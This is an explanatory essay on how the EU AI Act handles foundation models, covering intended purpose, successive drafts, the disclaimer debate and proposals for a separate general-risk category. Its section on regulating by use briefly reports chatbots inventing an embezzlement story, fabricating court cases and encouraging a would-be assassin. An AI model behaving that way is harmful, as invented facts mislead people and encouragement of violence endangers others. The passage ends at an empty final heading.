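# Whether foundation models need their own risk category and systemic-risk monitoring under the EU AI Act

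## How does the AI Act sort AI by risk, and why do foundation models fit badly?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties depend on what an AI system is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants faces heavy duties, while one that sells a spam filter faces none. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designed the law on that principle in 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. The large models behind those chatbots, called foundation models, have no single use. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) count the regulation of these models among the most controversial points of the negotiations. The dispute is over whether the models need their own risk category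 and whether their developers should have to look for harms to society at large.

### The four classes

According to the European Commission, the April 2021 proposal addressed the risks of specific uses of AI and sorted those uses into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The final law keeps this scheme.

The highest risk category covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or, except for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine such practices. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026.

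The high-risk class comes below the bans and takes up most of the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can fall into it. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment. Second, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the law, which names particular uses, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs, in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can keep an Annex III system out of the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment before the system goes on the market.

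The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the company that makes them. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, before the first sale the company must have a risk management process, maintain the quality of its data, make sure the system keeps logs, provide for human oversight, register the system in an EU database and supply instructions for use.

Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties. The maker of a chatbot must let people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI produced it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, in addition to the high-risk duties. All other systems carry no duties and are covered only by voluntary codes. When it proposed the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into this last group. That estimate predates the spread of foundation models,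 so it is better evidence of how narrow the Commission meant the law to be than of how many systems fall outside those duties today.

### Intended purpose

A system's risk class depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation are the evidence for that purpose. A use outside it can still count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if ordinary human behaviour is likely to lead to it.

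The Act's approach to risk comes from product-safety law. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, a group of EU laws on how goods reach the market. Under that framework, a manufacturer works out what a product is for, checks it against the requirements for that kind of product and affixes the CE marking to declare conformity. National market surveillance authorities then police what is on sale. This method suits products such as lifts, because the maker knows what people will do with a lift and can test for it.

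It also suits a good deal of AI. For example, a company might sell software that reads CVs and ranks candidates. The company markets it to recruiters, and recruitment is a listed use, so the software is high-risk. The company must check its data for bias and make sure that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. A company that sells a spam filter has no duties under the Act, because filtering spam is not a listed use.

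The two products may be almost identical technically. Both take in text and return a score, and one developer could build both by the same method. They differ legally only in their use. If an employer set the spam filter to discard job applications, the employer would be changing the filter's intended purpose and, under Article 25 of the Act, would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

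The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since both reinforced the idea and departed from it. Under its definition of a safety component, whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose that the provider gives it. But its new ban on sexual deepfakes goes beyond intended purpose, prohibiting providers from offering not only systems intended for making such images but also systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the ban even if it intended the product for other uses.

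### Models, systems and the companies around them

Intended purpose was an easier test to apply to the AI of the 2000s and 2010s, because developers built most of it for one task. Gstrein and colleagues describe how traditional machine learning needed a new model and a new set of human-labelled examples for every task. A developer who had to collect labelled tumour scans, for example, would almost certainly have known what the product was for. The models could also be very narrow. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s it became common to train a model on one task and then adjust it for another, so models became less specific to a single task.

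Developers train a foundation model on very large amounts of broad data, and it can then be the basis for many different applications. Gstrein and colleagues single out two properties of these models, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model's abilities arise from patterns in the data, without a designer having built in each one. Homogenisation means that one general model replaces many specialised ones. In the European debate, "foundation model" mostly refers to large language models, which produce text in response to written requests, and to multimodal models, which also handle images or sound.

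In the Act, "general-purpose AI model" means roughly the same thing as "foundation model". It refers to a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Parliament's June 2023 version defined foundation models separately, but the final text dropped that definition.

"Generative AI" refers to AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. The term overlaps with the others but doesn't mean the same thing. For example, a model that can only compose piano pieces is generative but not general-purpose. However, the lawmakers named large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model.

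A "general-purpose AI system" is a product that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is one. The model inside it is not a system by itself, because a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to count as one.

The AI Act's four risk classes apply to systems. A company that offers only a model, which customers reach through a programming interface and build into their own products, has sold no system, so there is nothing to classify. The Council and Parliament therefore added a chapter on models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules for models continue to apply after someone has built the model into a system. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose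 models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises, with some exceptions, systems that come from the same corporate group as the underlying model.

The Act also has legal terms for the organisations involved. A laboratory might train a language model, a software firm might build a recruitment product on it, and a hospital might use that product to fill nursing posts.

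- The laboratory is the *provider* of the model: it developed the model and placed it on the market.
- The software firm is a *downstream provider*, since it has integrated a model into a system. It is also the provider of that system and carries the duties that go with the system's class.
- The hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Earlier drafts of the law called it the "user".

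One company can have several of these roles. A company that makes a chatbot from its own model is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and is also a downstream provider. Someone who uses the chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer and has none of the other roles.

### One model, two uses

An office manager might ask a general chatbot for a farewell poem for a colleague in the morning, then paste in forty CVs and ask it to rank them in the afternoon. The model, interface and contract are the same for both tasks. Only the transparency duty is relevant to the poem, while ranking the CVs is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

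Gstrein and colleagues note that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into any of the four risk classes because, by definition, it has no specific purpose. The chatbot's class therefore depends on how its purpose is defined, and each option creates a problem. If the intended purpose is "general assistance", which names no listed high-risk use, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk class, and no one has to check whether it ranks applicants fairly. If the purpose covers everything the chatbot can do, it is high-risk even when it is writing poems. If the customer's use determines the class, the manager's employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties concerning training data it has never seen.

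Two readings of the law from 2026 differ on how to determine a system's intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that the user defines it by choosing the specific use, and may take on a provider's duties when that use is high-risk. The European Commission, in its draft guidelines of May 2026, starts from the provider's own documents. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider whose marketing encourages high-risk uses cannot avoid this classification by forbidding them in its terms of service.

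The Commission's reading is closer to the definition, which refers to the provider's intention and documents. DLA Piper's reading has support in Article 25, under which anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, but only if the system was not already high-risk. If the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, responsibility can pass to the office manager's employer. If the maker has advertised the chatbot for any task, it was already the provider of a high-risk system before she pasted in the first CV. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

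Even if it were settled who is responsible, the high-risk duties would be hard to apply to foundation models because they depend on a system having a specific purpose. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and misuse as use outside that purpose. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can test whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. For the maker of a general chatbot, that is one of an unlimited number of possible tests, and hardly any use counts as misuse if the chatbot is intended for any purpose.

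### How the EU made the law

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from national governments, each work out changes to it. The parliamentary briefing *Artificial intelligence act* describes the two as being on an equal footing, and neither can overrule the other. Negotiators from all three institutions then seek a compromise in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve the same text.

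ChatGPT appeared during this process and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Lawmakers had several options for regulating the models behind it. Some drafts would have exempted developers of general-purpose systems from duties under certain conditions. In 2023, the researchers Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos proposed a separate "general-risk" category. The final law has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The dates below come from Gstrein and colleagues and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

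- **21 April 2021:** The Commission publishes its proposal.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its version, with a definition of foundation models.
- **8 December 2023:** Negotiators reach a compromise after a 36-hour session.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament approves the text by 523 votes to 46. The Council follows on 21 May.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
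- **2 August 2025:** The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission can begin to enforce those duties.

The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were also due to start on that last date. In July 2026, Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the amending law, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, therefore, the developer of a new foundation model has duties that the Commission can enforce, while a firm that sells CV-ranking software built on that model does not have to follow the high-risk rules for another year.

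## Would excluding general-purpose AI have left it unregulated?

The separate duties for general-purpose models came late in the negotiations. Earlier drafts exempted the developer of a general-purpose system from duties because the system had no fixed use, or because the developer had disclaimed risky uses. Critics called this a loophole and warned that it would leave powerful AI unregulated. Software companies replied that the risky uses would stay regulated, no matter who had built the underlying model.

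The drafts excluded developers to different degrees. The Commission's April 2021 draft had no rule on general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed an express exemption. The Council's December 2022 position imposed duties on developers but exempted those that forbade all high-risk uses of their systems.

For example, a firm with twelve employees sells CV-screening software to employers under its own brand. The software uses a language model that the firm rents from a large developer, whose terms forbid hiring uses. Screening CVs is a high-risk use in every draft of the Act, so some company in this chain must meet the high-risk obligations.

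### The gap in the 2021 draft

Under the Commission's draft, a system with no particular purpose was not high-risk, so its developer owed at most the transparency duties. Under Article 28, another company became the provider, and so owed the high-risk duties, if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or substantially modified it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian draft, reproduces the Commission's wording.

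The CV-screening firm is therefore the provider. It must run a quality management system, write the technical documentation and assess its own compliance, since the draft required no outside assessor for recruitment software. The employer has the lighter duties of following the instructions, monitoring the software, keeping its logs and reporting serious incidents. The model's developer has no duties for the hiring tool. Its terms ban using the model for hiring, which helps to show that it never intended that use. But it would probably have no duties even without the ban, as long as it did not present the model as a hiring tool.

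The firm's most awkward duty concerns data. The draft required a high-risk system's training data to be relevant and representative for its purpose, but the firm has never seen the data behind the model it rents. The only help the draft offered was a recital stating that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and they create no duties by themselves.

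A second gap was that the rule on changed purposes covered only systems that were already high-risk. A general chatbot was not, so if an employer bought one and used it to rank job applicants, it was unclear whether anyone owed the high-risk duties. Belgium raised a related concern in comments on the draft that the Council of the EU (2021) collected that October. It asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier had to reduce the risk, and whether they could settle this by contract, which might pass all responsibility to the user.

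### The Slovenian exemption

The Commission had not addressed general-purpose systems, but Slovenia's draft added a rule for them. Under its Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the Act. A recital in the Council of the EU text gives the reason, which is that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The recital's examples are fairly ordinary functions, such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. The exemption applied to both open-source and commercial systems.

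In one respect, Article 52a excluded more than the earlier text, which did not mention general-purpose AI. The recital exempted general-purpose systems from "any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act, so on its wording even the transparency duties did not apply unless someone gave the system a purpose that the Act regulated.

Slovenia tightened the law in another respect. Anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider of the resulting system. A new clause in Article 28 also covered anyone who turned a harmless system into a high-risk one.

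The Slovenian text changes almost nothing for the CV-screening firm, which is still the provider and responsible for data it cannot see. The developer still has no duties, now under an express rule, and the ban in its terms on using the model for hiring doesn't affect this. But an employer that skips the firm and pastes CVs straight into the developer's chatbot now clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The text thus regulated the *use* of general-purpose AI more completely than the Commission's draft had, while placing all the duties on companies that knew little about the model.

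### The Council's duties and the disclaimer

France, which had taken over the presidency, deleted Article 52a in May 2022, less than six months after it was proposed. The French text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c to share responsibility more fairly along the chain. If a general-purpose system *might* serve a high-risk use, its developer would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements directly, including those on risk management, data and technical documentation. The text exempted small and medium-sized developers and introduced an exception for developers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

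The Czech presidency kept this structure but delayed the requirements. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, would have applied the high-risk requirements to developers of general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act. Such an act sets detailed rules, which the Commission adopts under the control of national governments. The Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force, which on the final law's timetable means until February 2026. Parliament's 2023 text, as the Council later noted, set its requirements for foundation models directly in the law.

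Article 4b also required developers to give companies building high-risk systems on their technology, such as the small firm, the information necessary to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

Article 4c exempted a provider from all of Article 4b if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to think the system might be misused. A provider that detected or heard of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate steps to prevent more. The Act's bans and transparency duties still applied.

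The CV-screening firm remains the provider of its product under this text too. What the developer owes now depends on its terms and on what it knows:

- **The terms forbid hiring but allow other high-risk uses.** The exception fails, because the developer has to exclude *all* such uses. It owes the adapted high-risk requirements once the implementing act applies, and it owes the firm information.
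- **The terms forbid every high-risk use, and the developer has no particular reason to expect misuse.** Article 4b falls away completely, including the duty to inform. The firm carries the high-risk duties without help. If the developer finds out what the firm is selling, it has to act, perhaps by closing the firm's account.
- **The terms forbid every high-risk use, but the developer knows that customers build hiring tools on its model.** The exclusion is not justified, and the developer owes the same duties as if it had never made one.

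An honest, well-enforced exclusion would have shut the firm out of the market rather than shifting the burden to it. The burden would have shifted if the developer banned the use on paper but did not check whether anyone was doing it. Article 4c made that easy because it required developers to act on misuse they detected or heard about, but did not require them to look for it.

### The experts' case against exclusion

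In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. The institute wrote the brief with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere, and the Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional and individual signatories. Sarah Myers West, a lead author, said in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that generative AI had drawn attention to the exemption, but that the exemption had always covered a wide range of AI not built for a particular purpose.

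In the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) start with harms that are present in a model before any customer adapts it. They mention models that produce hate speech against minorities, absorb narrow worldviews from their training data, or memorise and reproduce phone numbers and medical documents. In their view, these harms carry over into every product built on the model, and only changes to the model itself can address them.

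That is too strong. The CV-screening firm can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. It can also remove names and photographs beforehand, check the results by hand or rent a different model. None of this requires access to the training data. But the firm cannot repair the model, so each of the developer's other customers has to find the same fault, and some will miss it. Customers also cannot undo the developer's data collection, such as the scraping of people's images without their consent. Kak and colleagues are therefore largely right that the remedy for data collection and memorised personal details lies with the developer. On bias, the better argument is that one repair to the model costs less, and fails less often, than hundreds of repairs to products.

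They also acknowledge that bias differs across countries and applications, and that general-purpose tasks are too broad for anyone to confirm that a model works in every use. A developer's tests therefore could not replace the firm's own tests on CVs. Kak and colleagues accept this and want downstream companies to remain accountable for the context in which they apply a model.

They then argue that in most cases companies downstream cannot examine a model's training data or find out what its developer failed to test, while the developer can do both. The evidence for this is better, partly because access to data mattered under the Council of the EU's version of the Act. Article 10 of that version required the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for bias and identify gaps. A firm that rents a model through an interface cannot do that for the model's training data. The Future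 of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had warned that compliance might be impossible for small companies, which could then lose access to the most advanced systems.

The problem is less serious for some companies than for others. A large bank can make disclosure a condition of its contract, and a company that downloads an open model can test and retrain it without permission, though it may still not get the training data. But even opponents of developer duties saw that access was a problem. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), but in the same paragraph asked for guaranteed cooperation along the value chain so that the final provider could comply. Both sides therefore wanted downstream providers to get information, but they disagreed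 on whether the developer should also have to examine and improve the model.

Kak and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at the disclaimer. They compare it to privacy notices, which people rarely read or understand, and call it an escape clause for large developers. They say it would pass all liability to companies that lack the resources or access to deal with the risks. Helberger and Diakopoulos also criticise the disclaimer.

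The Act divides up regulatory duties, which are separate from liability to pay compensation. The Council of the EU text expressly left existing rights to compensation untouched, including those under the EU's product liability directive. A sentence in the instructions would not by itself have protected the developer from an injured person's claim, but it could have shifted the work of compliance, and the exposure to fines for failing to comply, to the firm. The party taking on these duties is not always weak, since it might be a bank or a ministry rather than a twelve-person firm.

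How easily the disclaimer would have worked depends on the phrase "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". On a strict reading, the developer of any popular chatbot has such reasons from the first day, so the exception covers almost nothing. On a lenient reading, a developer has them only once it knows of particular cases, and the exception covers most of the market. Kak and colleagues quote this condition but say little about it, and they leave out the duty to act on known misuse. They were still right that the text gave developers a reason to write a broad exclusion and then learn as little as possible about their customers.

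Bitkom wanted to widen the exception. Under its amendments, a developer would need to exclude only reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses, and the exclusion would fail only if the developer promoted the system for such uses. These changes would have made the lenient reading law. Bitkom also proposed one useful addition, which would let a developer give a particular customer written permission to build a high-risk product. The customer would take over the duties in exchange for the information it needed to fulfil them. If the developer agreed, this arrangement would have been better for the CV-screening firm than an unconditional disclaimer.

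The final law dropped Article 4c, but developers' terms still matter. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) predicted that intended purpose would shape acceptable-use policies and contract negotiations. In the same month, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that Microsoft was asking the EU how far developers had to go to stop customers from breaking the new rules.

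### The case for leaving developers out

Companies and trade associations argued the opposite throughout the negotiations. In September 2022, ten associations led by BSA (2022), which represents software companies, urged the EU to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI and to keep the Act's risk-based approach. Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that they called the change a "fundamental departure" from the original plan. These groups had an obvious interest in the outcome because they speak for companies that sell such systems, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

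They were right that the risky application would have remained regulated. All three texts impose the full set of high-risk duties on the CV-screening firm and give an applicant the same formal protection whether the firm trained its own model or rented one. If the firm cannot meet the requirements, it may not sell the product, so it has a reason to choose a developer that will answer its questions. This market pressure could have produced some of the disclosure that Kak and colleagues wanted. It would have worked best where customers had a choice of suppliers and enough business to offer them, but a twelve-person firm does not have that much business to offer.

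Laws other than the Act also applied. Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020) reports that Google told the Commission, before the Act was drafted, that many existing rules were technology-neutral and broad enough to cover AI, though there might be gaps in specific cases. Google made the same argument about compensation in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, saying that Europe's liability framework remained fit for purpose. The Council of the EU text described the Act as complementary to existing law on data protection, consumer protection, employment and product safety.

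Existing laws therefore already applied to several of the harms in the AI Now brief. If a model repeats someone's medical records, data protection law applies to the developer, whatever the AI Act says about intended purpose. Copyright law applies to the copying of protected works for training. If the hiring tool puts women at a disadvantage, the employer may be breaking discrimination law. Platform law can apply to hateful text written by a model once someone posts it on a social network.

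But these laws mostly depend on someone noticing the harm. The rejected applicant does not know how the tool scored other people, and an author may not know whether a model's training data contained her book. Data protection law requires some assessments in advance, but only of the risks created by processing personal data. None of these laws gave the developer of a general-purpose model a general duty to test it before release or to tell other companies the results. The EU judged its old liability rules inadequate, and in 2024 it replaced the product liability directive with one that expressly covers software, including AI.

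The industry's best argument was that a developer cannot know every use to which customers will put its model, and cannot control how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Microsoft (2023) objected that Articles 4a to 4c would in effect classify every system without a specific purpose in advance. The text largely supports this objection. For general-purpose systems, Article 4b replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use" in a high-risk setting, and almost any such system could be used in one. The Council's definition included translation and speech recognition, so the developer of a translation service might have had to plan for its use in asylum interviews and exam marking. A developer could reasonably have responded by forbidding all high-risk uses, and would not necessarily have done so to evade the rules.

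In a statement to the German parliament, Catelijne Muller made a version of the same argument, that a developer can never anticipate all the uses for which others will retrain its system, and concluded that general-purpose AI should be held to a higher standard, not a lower one. The two positions are easier to reconcile if duties are divided by the kind of risk. The developer chooses the training data and knows how it tested the model, whatever customers do later. The firm decides how to turn the model's output into a score, and the employer decides whom to reject. Teichmann (2026), writing about the adopted Act, divides duties similarly, based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and assigns transparency and safety duties to those who train foundation models. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI systems* (2022) had already argued for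 shared duties, because the Commission's framework would put them on either the original developer or whoever adapted the system.

When companies share responsibility, two of them may have to do the same work, or each may assume that the other has done it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, considers it useful to give one company primary responsibility before a product goes on sale, and asks for more cooperation and exchange of information afterwards. This supports having one company certify the CV tool, but it doesn't justify letting the model's developer stay silent when the firm asks about known faults.

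### What would have gone unregulated

Excluding general-purpose AI would not have left the technology unregulated, but it would have left the models' developers nearly unregulated under the AI Act. Under the 2021 draft, a developer that marketed no high-risk use would have had transparency duties at most. Under Article 52a, it would have had no duties for the general-purpose system as such. The Council's text of December 2022 gave developers duties unless they excluded every high-risk use in good faith, so AI Now Institute's warning about a loophole fits that text, but the word "exempt" does not. Whether many developers would have escaped those duties depends on how authorities would have read the misuse condition, which was never tested because the article never became law.

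The dispute over Articles 4a to 4c also distracted from a gap that none of the three texts closed. All of them dealt with general-purpose AI through the list of high-risk uses. Even without the disclaimer, Article 4b would have made developers prepare for the possible use of their models in areas such as hiring or policing. It would not have made them examine the effects of millions of people using the same chatbot for purposes not on the list, such as reading about an election or asking for advice on a family quarrel. If the chatbot gave all of them the same slanted account, no high-risk system or downstream provider would be involved, and these drafts would not have required any company to look for the harm.

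## What is the case for a separate general-risk category?

The Council's text was ten weeks old when two researchers proposed giving general-purpose AI a class of its own. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argue that such systems should form a "general-risk category in their own right", with duties that fit them. Helberger studies information law at the University of Amsterdam, and Diakopoulos studies communication and computer science at Northwestern University in the United States. Their essay is only a few pages long, so much of the reasoning for and against the idea comes from other authors. The argument has five steps:

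1. Generative AI systems have no intended purpose. Their providers do not build them for a particular context, so the customer decides whether a use is risky.
2. People use them on an unprecedented scale, partly because anyone with ordinary communication skills can do so.
3. If high-risk duties begin only when someone puts a system to a high-risk use, they begin too late. By then, flaws in the data or the model have spread to the products built on it.
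4. If every such system counts as high-risk because someone *might* use it that way, the law over-regulates.
5. General-purpose systems therefore need a separate class.

Helberger and Diakopoulos cite the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes as a precedent, because those duties apply wherever people use such systems. This makes their proposal for a general-risk category less radical than it sounds. But few other duties work in every setting the way telling people that they are talking to a machine does.

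### Purpose and scale

Providers can foresee some of the purposes of a general system. The essay itself cites OpenAI's terms, which already listed uses the company considered riskier, including healthcare, therapy, coaching, finance and news, and put extra conditions on them. A company that can list such uses can also test its model on some of them.

However, a list of likely uses does not solve the whole problem. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compare AI with geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer can follow one European standard for fabric used under roads and another for fabric used in dams because it knows the uses and there are few of them. The provider of a general-purpose model has no such short list.

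Some uses are also hard to foresee. Boine and Rolnick describe an experiment in which researchers got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Predicting reoffending was on the Act's high-risk list, but a developer checking a text generator would probably not have thought to test for it. Helberger and Diakopoulos would have made a stronger argument if they had written that these systems have more purposes than anyone can test. Under that argument, a provider could still be required to test for the most obvious risky uses.

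Scale is a weaker reason for this particular class, because search engines and navigation apps can also reach hundreds of millions of people, and each has a fairly clear purpose. But scale adds a kind of harm that the high-risk list doesn't cover. Boine and Rolnick point out that AI can affect society through small effects on many individuals, for example if people gradually lose the habit of thinking critically, or if a few companies' models become part of everyone's work. The number of users is a sensible trigger for a duty to look for such effects, whatever the system's purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggest such a duty for the largest models, based on EU platform law, because they think nobody can predict the risks well enough to list them in advance.

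Many AI systems are either general or widely used, but not both. It was easy to treat generality and scale of use as one problem in early 2023 because ChatGPT had both.

### Too late

The high-risk rules require a provider to reduce risks through the system's design. Boine and Rolnick note that this assumes the purpose is chosen before the system is built. With a general-purpose model the order is reversed, since a town council might decide to use the model for a sensitive task a year after its developer finished training it. The council could then ignore the law, drop the plan, or try to make someone else's model comply, which would mean obtaining the training data and probably retraining the model. Boine and Rolnick doubt that many local authorities could manage the third option.

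The main objection is that risk arises in use, so the law should regulate uses. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, want the full high-risk rules to apply only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, made the same case to the German parliament in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), comparing models to screws, which must meet strict aviation standards when used in spaceships but not when sold in a hardware shop. Google (2023) also wanted the rules for general-purpose AI to cover only systems in high-risk applications. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) recommends focusing on specific tasks, at least until there is more evidence, because harm often arises when people interact with AI, not while a model is learning.

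The screw analogy supports this position less than it seems to. A company that makes screws for aircraft has to meet aviation standards in manufacturing them, so by the same logic a developer that supplies models for hiring or policing would have some obligations too. The analogy is also weak because a screw maker can run a separate production line for aviation, while a model developer usually sells the same model to everybody.

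Regulating by use also misses harm in uses that nobody put on a list. Boine and Rolnick give several examples:

- ChatGPT invented a story that a US radio host had embezzled money.
- Lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. The high-risk list covered AI that helps judges to research the law, but not AI that helps lawyers.
- A companion chatbot called Replika encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

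The first two examples support a general class because the fault was the model's tendency to invent facts, which could have surfaced in almost any task. The third is less convincing because Replika had a specific purpose, companionship, and lawmakers could have added companion chatbots to the list. Boine and Rolnick's example of a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons is also less convincing. It shows that a model can be dangerous without any fault in its data, but the model was specialised.

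By the end of 2023, Hacker was putting more emphasis on regulating the model itself. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), he wrote that fixing an error "a thousand times" in deployment is worse than fixing it once at the source. A week earlier, another Verfassungsblog post (2023) had argued that strict rules for foundation models matter because people can adapt these models to every area of life, from cancer detection to credit scoring. Hacker's argument is again about cost. It holds for faults that are the same in every product, such as invented facts or poor security, but not for a fault that appears in only one use, where holding the deployer responsible costs less.

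### Too much

Helberger and Diakopoulos mention the danger of over-regulation in one sentence, while Hacker, Engel and Mauer discuss it in detail. They argue that the Council's text would require the provider of a model such as ChatGPT to analyse the risks to health, safety and every fundamental right in every possible high-risk use, test performance and security for each one, and plan remedies. They call this task close to impossible. Most of the work would concern uses that never happen, and the right remedy often depends on details that only the deployer knows.

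They also expected it to help the largest companies, which could best afford to try. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, came out of a research project at LMU Munich, a German university. The draft exempted research, but the exemption would probably have ended once the researchers released the model to the public.

Boine and Rolnick agree that nobody could meet the high-risk duties for a general-purpose system. Yet they reject adapting the law to developers and say that companies should release these systems only after proving them safe. These positions are hard to combine, because a requirement that no general-purpose system can meet is a ban on such systems. There may be reasons for a ban, but they would have to be stronger than those Boine and Rolnick give.

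The Council's text applied to systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes, and whether its duties came too late or went too far depended on how those words were read. Helberger and Diakopoulos feared that authorities would apply the duties only once a system was actually put to a risky use. Hacker, Engel and Mauer read the words as covering every conceivable use, which is the more natural meaning. The fear of acting too late fits the 2021 drafts better. By the time Helberger and Diakopoulos's essay appeared, a provider was more likely to face either unmanageable duties or, if it disclaimed high-risk uses, none at all.

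### What the class would contain

A separate class avoids this choice only if its duties differ from those for high-risk systems. The essay does not list the duties of the separate class, name a regulator for it, or settle which systems belong in it. It refers at different points to generative AI, to general-purpose AI "more broadly" and, for monitoring, to providers of "very large generative AI models".

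These gaps matter because a separate category with badly chosen duties can recreate the problem it was meant to solve. In 2023, Parliament drafted separate duties for foundation models, including one that required developers to assess risks with the help of independent experts. Hacker thought this amounted to classing all foundation models as high-risk. Boine and Rolnick thought Parliament's version was a significant improvement, but they objected to a different duty, which would have required developers to achieve "appropriate levels" of predictability, because no developer knew how to make such a model predictable.

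Hacker, Engel and Mauer criticize regulating models as such, but they come closest to a workable list. They propose three layers of rules. The first applies to all large generative models and covers transparency, some duties on training data, cybersecurity, environmental impact and the moderation of harmful content. The second applies the high-risk rules, including risk management, to particular high-risk uses. The third requires companies along the value chain to give each other the information they need to comply.

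The layer for all models is effectively a general-risk category, though it isn't called one. The dispute between the two pairs of ideas is therefore narrow. Both include special rules for the developer, and they differ mainly over whether the developer should have to assess risks that depend on how other people use the model. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to the basic duties, since Hacker cites a study that estimates compliance at roughly 1 per cent of development costs for models somewhat below the most advanced ones of 2023. There is no comparable figure for full risk management across all possible uses.

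### Extraction fairness

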